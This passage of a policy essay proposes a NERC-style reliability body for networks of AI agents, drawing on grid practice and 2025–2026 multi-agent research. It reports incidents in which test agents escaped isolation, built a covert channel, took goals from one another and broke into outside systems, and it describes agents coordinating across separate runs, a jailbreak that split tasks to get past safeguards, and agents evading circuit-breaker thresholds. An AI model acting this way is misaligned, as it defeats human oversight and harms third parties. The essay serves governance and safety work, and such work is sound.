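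The first finding is plausible, but the data are so erratic that even a large benefit might be impossible to measure. The cost argument also needs to account for rare disasters. Power Magazine puts the cost of managing compliance at $40,000 to $50,000 for a small company and hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large one, not counting new equipment. The 2003 blackout cost billions of dollars, so preventing even one like it would pay for a lot of compliance work.

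The best evidence for the standards is the record of outages caused by trees. Trees contributed to the 2003 blackout and to several other major blackouts in the decade before it. First and Faugust report that no contact between trees and power lines has caused a cascading failure in the twenty years since. The worst outage from such contact in that period, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and 270 megawatts of demand, and affected only one neighboring system.

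If tree-related cascades had continued at one every five years, the chance of none in twenty years would be about 2 percent. At one every ten years, the chance would be about 14 percent. Luck is therefore a less likely explanation here than for large blackouts in general, though First and Faugust do not rule out "sheer luck". The years before 2003 may also have been unusually bad, and utilities had reasons to trim their trees after the blackout even without a penalty. Trees still touch lines, so the absence of cascades may be partly due to better relay settings and alarms, which help keep one line's failure from spreading to others.

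The main evidence against self-regulation is Winter Storm Uri, which led to the largest deliberate power cuts in US history. The storm showed that NERC had been slow to act on a danger it already knew about. It did not test winterization standards, since none was binding yet.

### Nothing to compare with

The 2007 change also affected the records, because reporting disturbances to NERC had been largely voluntary until then. Hines and colleagues found that 13 percent of the large events reported to the Department of Energy between 2000 and 2006 were missing from NERC's data, although most of these were local storm outages. A rise in NERC's count after 2007 could therefore reflect more complete reporting.

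The standards also became binding in all 48 contiguous states on the same day, which left no similar group of utilities without them for comparison. Alaska and Hawaii are exempt, but their grids are small and isolated. Ontario made standards mandatory earlier, but it shares an interconnection with US states where they were still voluntary.

Narrower comparisons are more promising. Once ride-through rules for data centers take effect, engineers could compare how sites just above and just below the 50-megawatt threshold respond to the same voltage dip, if both groups have recording devices. A standards body for AI agents could plan such comparisons from the start by collecting failure reports before a rule becomes binding, then applying the rule to different groups of companies at different times.

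## How failures spread among AI agents and who sets rules now

Even with decades of blackout records, researchers have not determined how much mandatory standards help the grid, and those who study AI agents have far less evidence. Most of it comes from laboratory experiments published in 2025 and 2026, plus a few incidents in which agents affected real systems. The existing rules for connecting agents are voluntary, and the binding laws deal with individual developers.

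### Errors that pass from one agent to another

When an agent works alone, its mistakes stay contained, but in a team another agent may accept a mistake as valid input and build on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure. Agents that run on the same model are less likely to catch the error because they share blind spots. Agents also tend to lose track of the team's overall goal, so a bad result can pass through several steps unchecked. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that malicious instructions can also pass through several rounds of delegation and override the system's intended purpose.

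How far an error spreads depends on whether each agent amplifies, weakens or corrects it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects in individual agents, then used the measurements to predict how errors would affect the whole system. In tests of six ways of organizing agents, using three Qwen models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Grid operators do something similar when they simulate the loss of a power line. The researchers could test every agent, but a company usually can't test its suppliers' agents.

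Models also differ in how well they spot false reports. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the false source by comparing them, but nobody had told it to check. On a route-choosing task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

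Making agents more suspicious would cause other problems. Anthropic also asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. Each agent had only some of the facts, and the facts they all had favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85 percent of the time, and groups running other models only 17 to 36 percent. An agent that distrusts its peers may catch more lies, but it may also ignore the one peer that has the decisive fact.

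### Agents that make the same choice

Some group failures need no bad message at all. In an experiment described in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to service A or service B. A could complete six jobs and B could complete two, so the number completed was:

J = min(x, 6) + min(9 − x, 2)

Here x is the number of agents that chose A. The group could complete eight jobs if six or seven agents chose A. But the agents had identical instructions and could not see each other's choices. When they learned that A had just completed a job, all nine sometimes chose it. The group then completed six jobs and left B idle, even though each agent had used the evidence sensibly. If the agents had known the capacities and each had chosen A with 81 percent probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

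The waste can be much larger. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Safety checks that nobody makes

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated 27 sepsis patients and nobody else would cost, on average:

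(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals, and the researchers measured how much safety the agents gave up. Each team had eight coders that could not message each other and a manager that divided the work into eight parts. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't tell how safe a team will be by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

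The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviors, the difference fell to 0.039, so the behaviors explained:

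(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 = 84%

This is good evidence for the sepsis task, although it is a statistical association and another Claude model labeled the behaviors. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, with a safety lead that could change any part of the program. A reliability coordinator similarly has both a wide view and the authority to act. But one owner controlled every agent in these teams and could appoint a lead. Agents that work for different companies have no common owner to do that.

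### One agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and share a limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each scenario, they compared one agent serving everyone with a team with one agent per user. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

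The single agent did better in every setting. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could exchange messages.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

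In the fourth setting, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a supervisor that measured only the group's total output could miss the harm to individual users.

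The remedies also varied in how well they worked. An extra agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the single agent on the computing budget task. In the group orders, putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, because agents often placed the order before they had read a message about another user's request. When the researchers reran failed orders with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1 percent of cases, compared with 45.5 percent in a rerun without the check.

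That check is the closest either study comes to a rule for containing failures, because it works regardless of what the agents intend. Both studies show groups of agents doing worse than a single agent, but neither measured a cascade, in which a failure spreads from one company to the next.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolation, exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent paused because it thought an action was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Other agents read the messages and refused to take part.

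OpenAI also missed warnings. One of its teams had noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand their significance. Repairs happened to erase the messages, but the agents had rebuilt the channel by July 8. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Grid operators may likewise exceed a critical limit for at most 30 minutes, but many important grid failures happen faster than that.

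It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged bad behavior more than they caused it.

Other incidents also involved several agents:

- OpenAI agents turned a German website into a bulletin board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). They left more than 15,000 edits in May and June, and nobody detected the activity until late August, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports.
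- During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate, according to Anderson.
- A hacking group used Claude for an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It split the work into harmless-looking tasks for different agents, which got past the model's safeguards.

The Hugging Face break-in and the Mythos 5 case began in tests, so they are weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary commercial use fail. The espionage campaign was deliberate misuse by people. In all of these cases the agents came from a single developer. None shows a failure passing through agents deployed by several companies, which is the problem a body like NERC would exist to prevent.

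### Protocols for connecting agents

Two open protocols standardize much of how agents communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. In 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects (InfoQ, 2025). Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are also members of the A2A project.

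MCP went to a separate body under the Linux Foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation, which started in December 2025. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists its eight top-tier members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has one seat on the committee that reviews proposals for new projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Members that joined later include government organizations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

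These groups have the technical knowledge a standards body would need, and they work on the connections between agents. But a protocol mainly specifies how systems exchange messages, and two agents can follow it perfectly while passing on an error. Companies can also choose not to use it. Committee seats come with top-tier membership, whereas NERC gives large and small electricity customers each their own segment in its ballot, however few voters they have.

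### Federal guidance and threat sharing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards, began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as supporting industry-led standards, supporting open protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. Booth (2026) continues the work on identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series. Reliable identities would help a supervisor find out whose agent started a failure.

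In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises these organizations to limit communication between agents to intended channels, build ways to stop agents quickly, and hold drills. It also defines two kinds of event:

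- In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or escape human oversight.
- A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

Counting near-misses is sensible, since NERC also learns from events in which no customer loses power. But the definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by an attacker's instructions. If many companies' agents passed a malicious message to one another, the event might therefore count only as a cybersecurity incident.

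Large AI developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, the Forum runs channels for sharing vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and has no part in mandatory incident reporting. The slides warn against sharing arrangements that accidentally create a duty to report. NERC separated its threat-sharing center from its enforcement staff because of a similar worry. The Forum's channels concern developers' models, so they may not reach the companies whose agents pass on an error.

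Nobody has yet settled who should do what after an incident. NIST's November bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### State laws on incident reports

Until recently, the government relied largely on developers' promises to notify it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, only a voluntary commitment to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection.

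California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

Both laws put the duty to report incidents on the company that developed the model, so a bank or retailer that runs agents on someone else's model has no such duty. SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly, covering events such as a loss of control that injures someone. A pricing error that spread through several companies' purchasing agents and cost them a few million dollars would probably not qualify.

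| Source of rules | Binding? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | No | Connections between agents, tools and companies |
| NIST's agent initiative | No | Connections, security and identity |
| The October 2026 federal practices | No | Agents within one organization |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Threats to and from developers' models |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Individual developers |

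### Proposals for a body like NERC

In a 2024 proposal for CEPA, Covino suggests regulating AI on the model of the electric grid, with a new industry body built from the Frontier Model Forum and the safety commitments that developers have already made. As a precedent, Covino cites a bill with Republican sponsors and industry support that would create a non-government regulator for water utilities' cybersecurity.

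Covino argues that US policy puts too much of the burden on companies that use AI and too little on those that build it. Covino's example is a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which forced Delta Air Lines to cancel flights. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, while Covino expected CrowdStrike to escape legal consequences. The example is also a good argument for supervising networks, since one supplier's mistake disrupted another company.

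Covino acknowledges difficulties besides lax standards and industry capture. AI developers prefer the present situation and have far more political influence than small water utilities. Congress would also have to create or choose an overseer with enough technical skill, and the grid's oversight system took decades to develop.

The Forum would be an awkward basis for a body that supervises agent networks. It represents developers, but many of the companies that connect and run agents use the developers' models rather than building their own. If these companies had no vote, the body would resemble NERC's current project on data centers, in which utilities have more influence over the rules than the companies that must follow them. The body would also lack the knowledge that companies running agents have about how their agents interact.

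*A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) gives government the leading role. Developers would have to make a national security case for each frontier system before deploying it, and any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. They would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to strengthen their security. Such requirements would spread the lesson from one company's failure faster than NERC's alerts, which companies can decline to follow. But the plan targets threats to national security, so it would probably miss the small, repeated failures that NERC studies for early signs of a larger one.

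Hassabis's plan for a body modelled on FINRA has received more political attention than Covino's. But the plan's pre-release tests would reveal gaps like those described in *Aligning AI Teams* only if they covered teams of agents.

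## What a reliability organization for agent networks could require

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* lists NERC among the precedents for a "frontier AI regulatory organization". In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) writes that this organization would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. A reliability organization for agent networks would also need rules for the connections between agents.

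Researchers have proposed many such rules separately, and grid practice suggests others. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that monitoring software, firewalls for agents and shared oversight, which these rules would depend on, are not yet ready for confident use.

The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes agents that share an agreed set of rules from agents that meet in the open with no common authority. A reliability organization would bring more agents under shared rules. In mid-2026 the institute found that few companies deliberately connected their agents to one another. It expects shared infrastructure to be much cheaper to build now than after agents are operating at scale.

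### Who would have to register

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes registering any company that has a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to their own advantage. The supervisor could also designate companies case by case.

Training compute is a poor measure of risk in a network. A modest model that approves payments for hundreds of companies could do more damage than a powerful one that drafts internal memos. NERC registers companies by function, and the same approach for agent networks would cover three groups: developers, companies that run agents with power to act on others, and operators of shared services such as tool directories and payment systems.

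Size thresholds could use some of the six dimensions of autonomy in *Assured autonomy*, which include how much an agent may commit its owner to, how fast it acts and how people can override it. That paper is about design and does not propose a registration test, but those three dimensions suggest one:

E = r × v × t

E is the most money a company's agents could commit before anyone stopped them. If the agents make r commitments a minute, each worth at most v, and the company needs t minutes to stop them, E is r × v × t. For a retailer whose agents place 600 orders a minute, worth up to $200 each, E is $1.2 million if stopping them takes 10 minutes. Stopping them in one minute would reduce E to $120,000. Hospitals and other services where the main harm isn't financial would need a different measure.

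Any size threshold would miss small companies that all run the same model. Developers and hosting companies could therefore report how many customers use each version of a model, and the organization could place duties on the supplier when the total is large.

Registration would have to be compulsory. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careful companies could lose business to careless ones. Voluntary certificates can also mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which websites with a privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

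### Identity, messages and a stop signal

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would give every agent, including those created by other agents, a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and reveal it when someone needs to trace an incident.

Payment companies already do part of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which began in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks see that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf.

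Canceling an identity or a permission is harder than issuing one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a buyer who cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A reliability organization could require agents to check their authority again just before each large commitment. It could also keep a shared list of canceled identities, since open networks have no reliable way to announce cancellations.

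Common message formats would prevent some errors, but two companies can use the same field differently. One might read "deadline" as the dispatch date and the other as the delivery date. The Gradient Institute proposes a shared vocabulary, a step in which both agents restate the terms before committing, and a cooling-off period in which their owners can cancel.

Standardizing too much is risky. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, point out that flawed internet protocols became almost impossible to replace once they were in use worldwide. It is safer to require only a short core standard that covers the sender, its authority, the task and how to stop it. Protocols such as MCP and A2A could evolve around that core.

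Tomašev and colleagues want a standard stop signal that lets authorized overseers halt an agent and any work it has passed to others, along with a safe procedure for restarting. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, add that agents under stress could switch to simpler and more cautious behavior instead of stopping. A network could therefore have separate signals for slowing down and stopping. Both would need strong authentication, because someone could easily use a forged stop signal to shut down a competitor or a whole market.

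### Rules that contain a failure

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes containment inside one company as a set of nested limits. An agent runs in a sandbox, with restricted access to files and networks and caps on its requests and budget. Tighter limits reduce the possible damage but also make the agent less useful. A reliability organization could leave the inner limits to each company and set only the outer ones, on requests and spending that affect others. It would have to apply these outer limits to the combined total for all of an owner's agents, since an owner could evade a limit on each agent by starting more agents.

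Tomašev and colleagues would add circuit breakers that respond to sudden changes, such as a jump in transactions or one group of agents taking an unusual share of computing power. The mildest response would be to raise fees or slow the agents involved, and the most severe would be to pause all non-essential activity.

Someone has to decide in advance which work is non-essential, and most companies would call their own work essential. Grid load shedding avoids this argument by assigning a share of demand to each block. A reliability organization could similarly require each company to divide, say, 30 percent of its normal traffic into three blocks and choose the tasks in each. The company would then drop the blocks in sequence to relieve an overloaded service.

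A corrupted instruction calls for isolation instead. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, so that a service could close them during an outbreak while people kept using the service. The channels would work poorly if few agents used them, and agents can write ordinary software that connects by other routes.

Isolation can also be based on the dependencies between agents. In an example with 17 agents in *Recursive Governance* (2026), when one agent fails, the six that depend on it, directly or through others, are blocked, and the remaining ten keep working. A single company can map the dependencies among its own agents. To trace them across companies, agents would have to label each instruction with its origin and pass the label on, which the Gradient Institute calls taint tracing.

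Automatic cut-offs can also be dangerous, as the data centers in Virginia showed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that a compromised circuit breaker disconnect its system by default. That is sensible for a single dangerous system, but less so for a service that many others depend on. *MI9* (2025) notes that stopping a trading agent halfway through a transaction can expose its owner to losses, and that blocking an agent that monitors risk can leave a whole trading desk unsupervised.

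The N-1 criterion suggests limiting how many companies can withdraw their agents at once. Suppose ten companies' agents each check a tenth of a network's payments, and each company has 20 percent spare capacity. If one company withdraws, the other nine each take on 11 percent more work and can cope. If two withdraw, the remaining eight each need to take on 25 percent more and become overloaded. A rule could require companies to finish or hand over their work before withdrawing, and to return in stages. A company would still have to cut off an agent that was causing harm immediately, so the network would need enough spare capacity to lose at least one checker without notice.

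### How much containment could achieve

A simple model shows why small limits on spread can matter. If each failure triggers λ others on average, and λ is below 1, the average number of failures in a cascade is:

N = 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

In a hypothetical network where each failure directly triggers an average of 0.95 more (λ = 0.95), the average cascade has 20 failures. If containment rules cut λ to 0.80, the average falls to 5. A reduction of only about 16 percent in λ therefore removes three quarters of all failures. To get the same result by prevention alone, companies would have to avoid three quarters of the initial failures.

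The benefit depends heavily on the starting point. The table applies the same 16 percent cut to three values of λ.

| λ before | Failures per cascade | λ after | Failures per cascade | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.80 | 5 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.73 | 14% |
| 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.24 | 1.31 | 6% |

The 0.28 in the last row comes from *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017), which measured it for one utility's transmission lines. If agent networks turned out to be that resilient, money would be better spent on preventing the first failure than on containment. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the equivalent number for AI agents as something to estimate for each deployment, because a test of one step cannot reveal it.

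The average also hides how much cascades vary. If the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, the standard deviation of cascade size is:

σ = √(λ / (1 − λ)³)

The standard deviation of cascade size is about 87 failures when each failure directly causes 0.95 more on average (λ = 0.95), and 10 when λ is 0.80. At 0.95, 39 percent of cascades stop at a single failure, while a few grow to hundreds. Cascades among real agents may vary even more. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) experiments, a few agents did most of the spreading, so limiting those agents would achieve more than limiting all agents equally.

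The formula also overstates the size of large cascades because it assumes that a cascade never runs out of agents and never reaches the same one twice. It leaves out shared causes, which is more dangerous because a flaw in a popular model could start thousands of failures at once even if none of them triggered another. It does not include time or harm either, so it counts a wrong restaurant booking the same as a wrong drug order.

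It also treats all agents alike. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) handles several kinds of component by replacing λ with a table of how often failures of one kind trigger failures of another. Even that version does not represent how failures spread, so it cannot predict which rule would lower λ, though it can be used to check whether a rule has worked.

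### Who could order a halt

No single company can stop a failure that is spreading through several marketplaces, model registries and identity providers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that no standards body has brought their operators together to plan a joint halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes that governments prepare ways to divide networks and have the power to order emergency shutdowns across industries.

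A narrower arrangement could be modeled on the grid's reliability coordinators. Rules written before any emergency could give a coordinator for agents the authority to order registered companies to slow or isolate specified traffic. Companies could refuse for safety or legal reasons, but not because they would lose money. The statute should also protect a coordinator from liability for a mistaken order given in good faith.

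Agents often act faster than a human coordinator can react, so automatic limits would have to respond first. The coordinator would then make decisions such as whether to continue a pause and in what order to restore services. To do this, the coordinator would need to see traffic volumes, rejected requests and the settings of companies' automatic cut-offs, but usually not message contents.

Concentrating this power is risky. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful companies, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and disable it or turn it against others. Separate coordinators for payments, cloud computing and other services would limit the damage if one were captured. They would also create boundaries like those between grid coordinators.

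### Reporting failures

The Gradient Institute would require members to share incident reports, because a failure that starts in one company may cause damage in another. Each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions, and a shared log would reveal any later changes, though a signature wouldn't prove that a record is true.

Based on grid practice, a reliability organization could require companies to report when they lose track of their agents, when a failure reaches another company, or when an automatic limit stops a failure just in time. None of these triggers should have a minimum duration like the one in Europe's incident scale. Voluntary warnings should go to separate staff, as they do at NERC's threat-sharing center.

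The reports should also make it possible to measure λ. Simple records were enough to do this for power lines. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage* (2018) sorts 10,942 outages into 6,687 cascades by their start times alone, with a new cascade beginning whenever an outage starts more than an hour after the previous one. That method would fail for agents, because thousands of unrelated errors may occur in the same minute. Each report would need to identify the message or task that led to the failure.

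Thomas would also have each developer appoint a safety officer. These officers would form a committee modeled on NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee, with direct access to the organization's board. Companies that run agents should also have seats on the committee, since they would often notice failures between agents before the developers did.

### The agency that can order rules

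A public agency would have to approve the organization's rules and be able to demand new ones. According to Thomas, FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate, whereas the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would let the agency request a rule by a legal deadline and issue its own if the organization failed to respond adequately.

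This account slightly understates FERC's power, because FERC can also reject a poor standard. But FERC can't put its own text into force, and *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* recommends that Congress let FERC modify proposed standards directly.

Thomas's version suits agent networks better than FERC's present powers, because a gap of even a few months could be serious. It would also give the industry a reason to write an acceptable rule first. The agency would need enough engineers to make the threat believable, and Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. A charge on computing providers would fund the organization, but the agency supervising it would have ordinary government limits on pay.

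The Cato Institute sketches a lighter arrangement in which independent technical bodies set standards for evaluating models, accredited evaluators test some of the models, and the government acts as a backstop. That could work for known dangers in individual models, but it would not give anyone the authority to limit traffic between companies or order a halt.

### Agents have no common frequency

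Agents have no shared signal like the frequency that load-shedding relays read.

Computers on the internet send data more slowly when some of it goes missing, so millions of senders can respond to congestion without a coordinator. A reliability organization could similarly require agents to slow down when a service delays or rejects their requests. This would only help with overload, because a false message can arrive on time and in order.

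Without a common signal, a rule cannot rely on agents everywhere to detect corruption independently and act at once. Rate limits would change but still work, because each service can apply them by counting its own traffic. Isolation and staged shedding would depend on shared monitoring and on signals sent over a network, which can fail or be attacked.

### Agents can adapt to the rules

Unlike a relay in a power grid, an AI agent may look for ways around the limits set for it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. They and the Gradient Institute recommend keeping the triggers of circuit breakers secret.

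One strength of grid rules is that companies know what their equipment must withstand, and secrecy conflicts with this. The organization could publish its hard limits, since an agent that stays just below one is obeying it, and hide only the warning signs that lead to an investigation or a temporary pause. The public agency and the coordinator would have to know the hidden warning signs, so that someone outside the organization could check whether it used them fairly.

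Agents that adapt can therefore behave badly without setting off a fixed, public alarm, but a cap on requests or spending still limits them. Adaptation also makes rules about messages harder to maintain. The Gradient Institute warns that agents may drift toward compressed formats that people cannot read. A rule could require a readable summary with each message, though the summary might not match what the agents were doing.

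### Agents cross borders and cost little to start

A rule that tried to register every agent would fail. Almost anyone can start an agent, often from another country, whereas a power plant is expensive to build and connects to the grid at a known place. A voting or reputation system that counted agents as if they were independent would also fail, because one person can run many of them. Security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

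The organization could instead regulate the services that agents depend on. Payment companies, cloud providers and large marketplaces are far fewer than agents, and they could refuse or slow any agent without a verified owner. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a deposit that an agent's owner would lose after harmful conduct. This would discourage people from creating thousands of identities, but a large deposit would also keep out small companies.

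The same method would also cover some foreign agents. Thomas would bar US cloud hosts and resellers from offering a foreign model until the organization had certified the US version. Thomas concedes that determined individuals would get around this but expects the rule to work better on businesses. NERC's standards are easier to apply across the border because Canadian provinces have adopted them under their own laws. An AI body would need similar agreements before its orders could bind companies abroad.

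National borders and easy entry therefore rule out both a complete register of agents and a stop signal that reaches all of them. Identity rules and rate limits could still apply, but only as conditions for using regulated services, so agents that never use those services would stay outside the system.

### Agents change faster than standards

Morabito and Tatipamula note that models, prompts and tools can change within days or weeks. Even NERC's quick work on data centers took about eight months. A rule that named a particular model or protocol version could be obsolete before companies had voted on it.

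Rules that specify results, like NERC's load-shedding standard, would last longer than rules written for particular models. One for agents could require a company to be able to stop all its outgoing payments within 10 seconds, whichever model it used. The company would have to test this again whenever it changed the model, the tools or the agents' permissions.

Test results would also need an expiry date, because the network changes even when a company's own agent does not. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a booking agent that passes its test in a market with a handful of other agents but six months later competes with dozens for the same places.

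AI agents change too quickly for detailed rules about their internal workings to stay useful. Containment rules could stay in place, but their numerical limits would need frequent revision. The organization's staff could be allowed to tighten a limit for, say, 90 days while a permanent change went through the ordinary process. The public agency could cancel the temporary limit at any time, and it would expire unless renewed.
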